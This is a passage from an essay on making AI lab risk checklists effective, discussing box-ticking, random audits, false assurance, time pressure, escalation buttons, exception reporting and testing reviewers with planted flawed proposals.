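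To prevent box-ticking, Koessler and Schuett suggest explaining the purpose of a checklist and monitoring whether staff use it correctly. Counting completed forms isn't enough, because people can fill in a form without thinking. Hospitals have a better measure, the WHO Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale, which assesses how a team behaves while it goes through the checklist (*Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization*). A lab could have an observer sit in on some reviews and note whether anyone asked a question or looked at the evidence.

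Pilots use another remedy, in which one person reads out each item and another confirms it. This takes two people's time, so a lab might use it only for decisions that are hard to reverse. For other decisions, the lab can check a random sample of forms. If it checks 5% of them, an employee who invents the answers on 30 forms has about a 79% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95³⁰), provided the check reveals every false answer.

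A completed checklist can give people false assurance and make them less careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a team's informal discussions catch 70% of serious problems and a new checklist catches 60%. If the team uses both and their misses are independent, it catches 88%. If the team drops the discussions because it has a checklist, it catches only 60%, and the lab is less safe than before. Participants in the fairness study remembered something similar from software security, where people had ticked every item and wrongly believed their product was secure.

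"The reviewer found none of the five listed problems" is a more accurate result than "approved as safe", and it reminds readers that there may be other problems. A lab can also show on the form what share of planted flaws the checklist has missed in tests. Reviewers who go through items one by one can miss a problem that arises from a combination of them. Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist* gives the example of people who belong to several groups at once, such as older women, and face harms that a team would miss if it considered age and gender separately. The reviewer should therefore read the answers together before approving anything.

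Koessler and Schuett add that people who use a risk assessment technique without the necessary knowledge may get a false sense of security. Employees should be able to answer "I don't know" without it counting as a failure, because otherwise they will guess. The decision rule should treat that answer as a reason for review.

An engineer in the fairness study said, "I get paid to go fast", and explained that competitors released something every week. Under that pressure, a two-hour form is unlikely to be completed carefully the day before a launch. The lab should include time for the checklist in the project plan from the start and ask the questions early enough that a bad answer doesn't ruin the schedule. Senior managers have to accept some delays in practice, because staff will judge the checklist by what happened to the last person who stopped a project.

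Several participants wanted a "big red button" that anyone could press without becoming known as a troublemaker. The Michigan hospitals had something close to it. A lab should protect employees who use the button in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false, and investigate quickly so that a false alarm delays work by hours instead of weeks. It shouldn't reward teams for the number of forms they complete, since that would again reward speed.

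Koessler and Schuett warn that introducing risk assessment techniques may be easier and cheaper than following through on the results. A lab can answer every question honestly, discover a serious danger and still go ahead if nobody has to act on the answers. A gate like the one on computing power for research projects could also cover publishing a paper or giving an agent access to customers' accounts.

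Some exceptions are unavoidable. The lab should keep a written reason for each one and report the number of exceptions to the company's directors every few months. If managers override the same rule in 15 of 20 cases, the directors should find out whether the rule or the managers are wrong.

A lack of overrides can mean that the projects were harmless or that the reviewer has stopped reading. Suppose a reviewer has approved all 200 projects in a year without asking for a change. The lab could plant a few proposals with serious flaws and find out within a month whether the reviewer catches them. If the reviewer approves those too, the lab should give the job to someone else and look again at the projects approved that year, starting with those it can still change.
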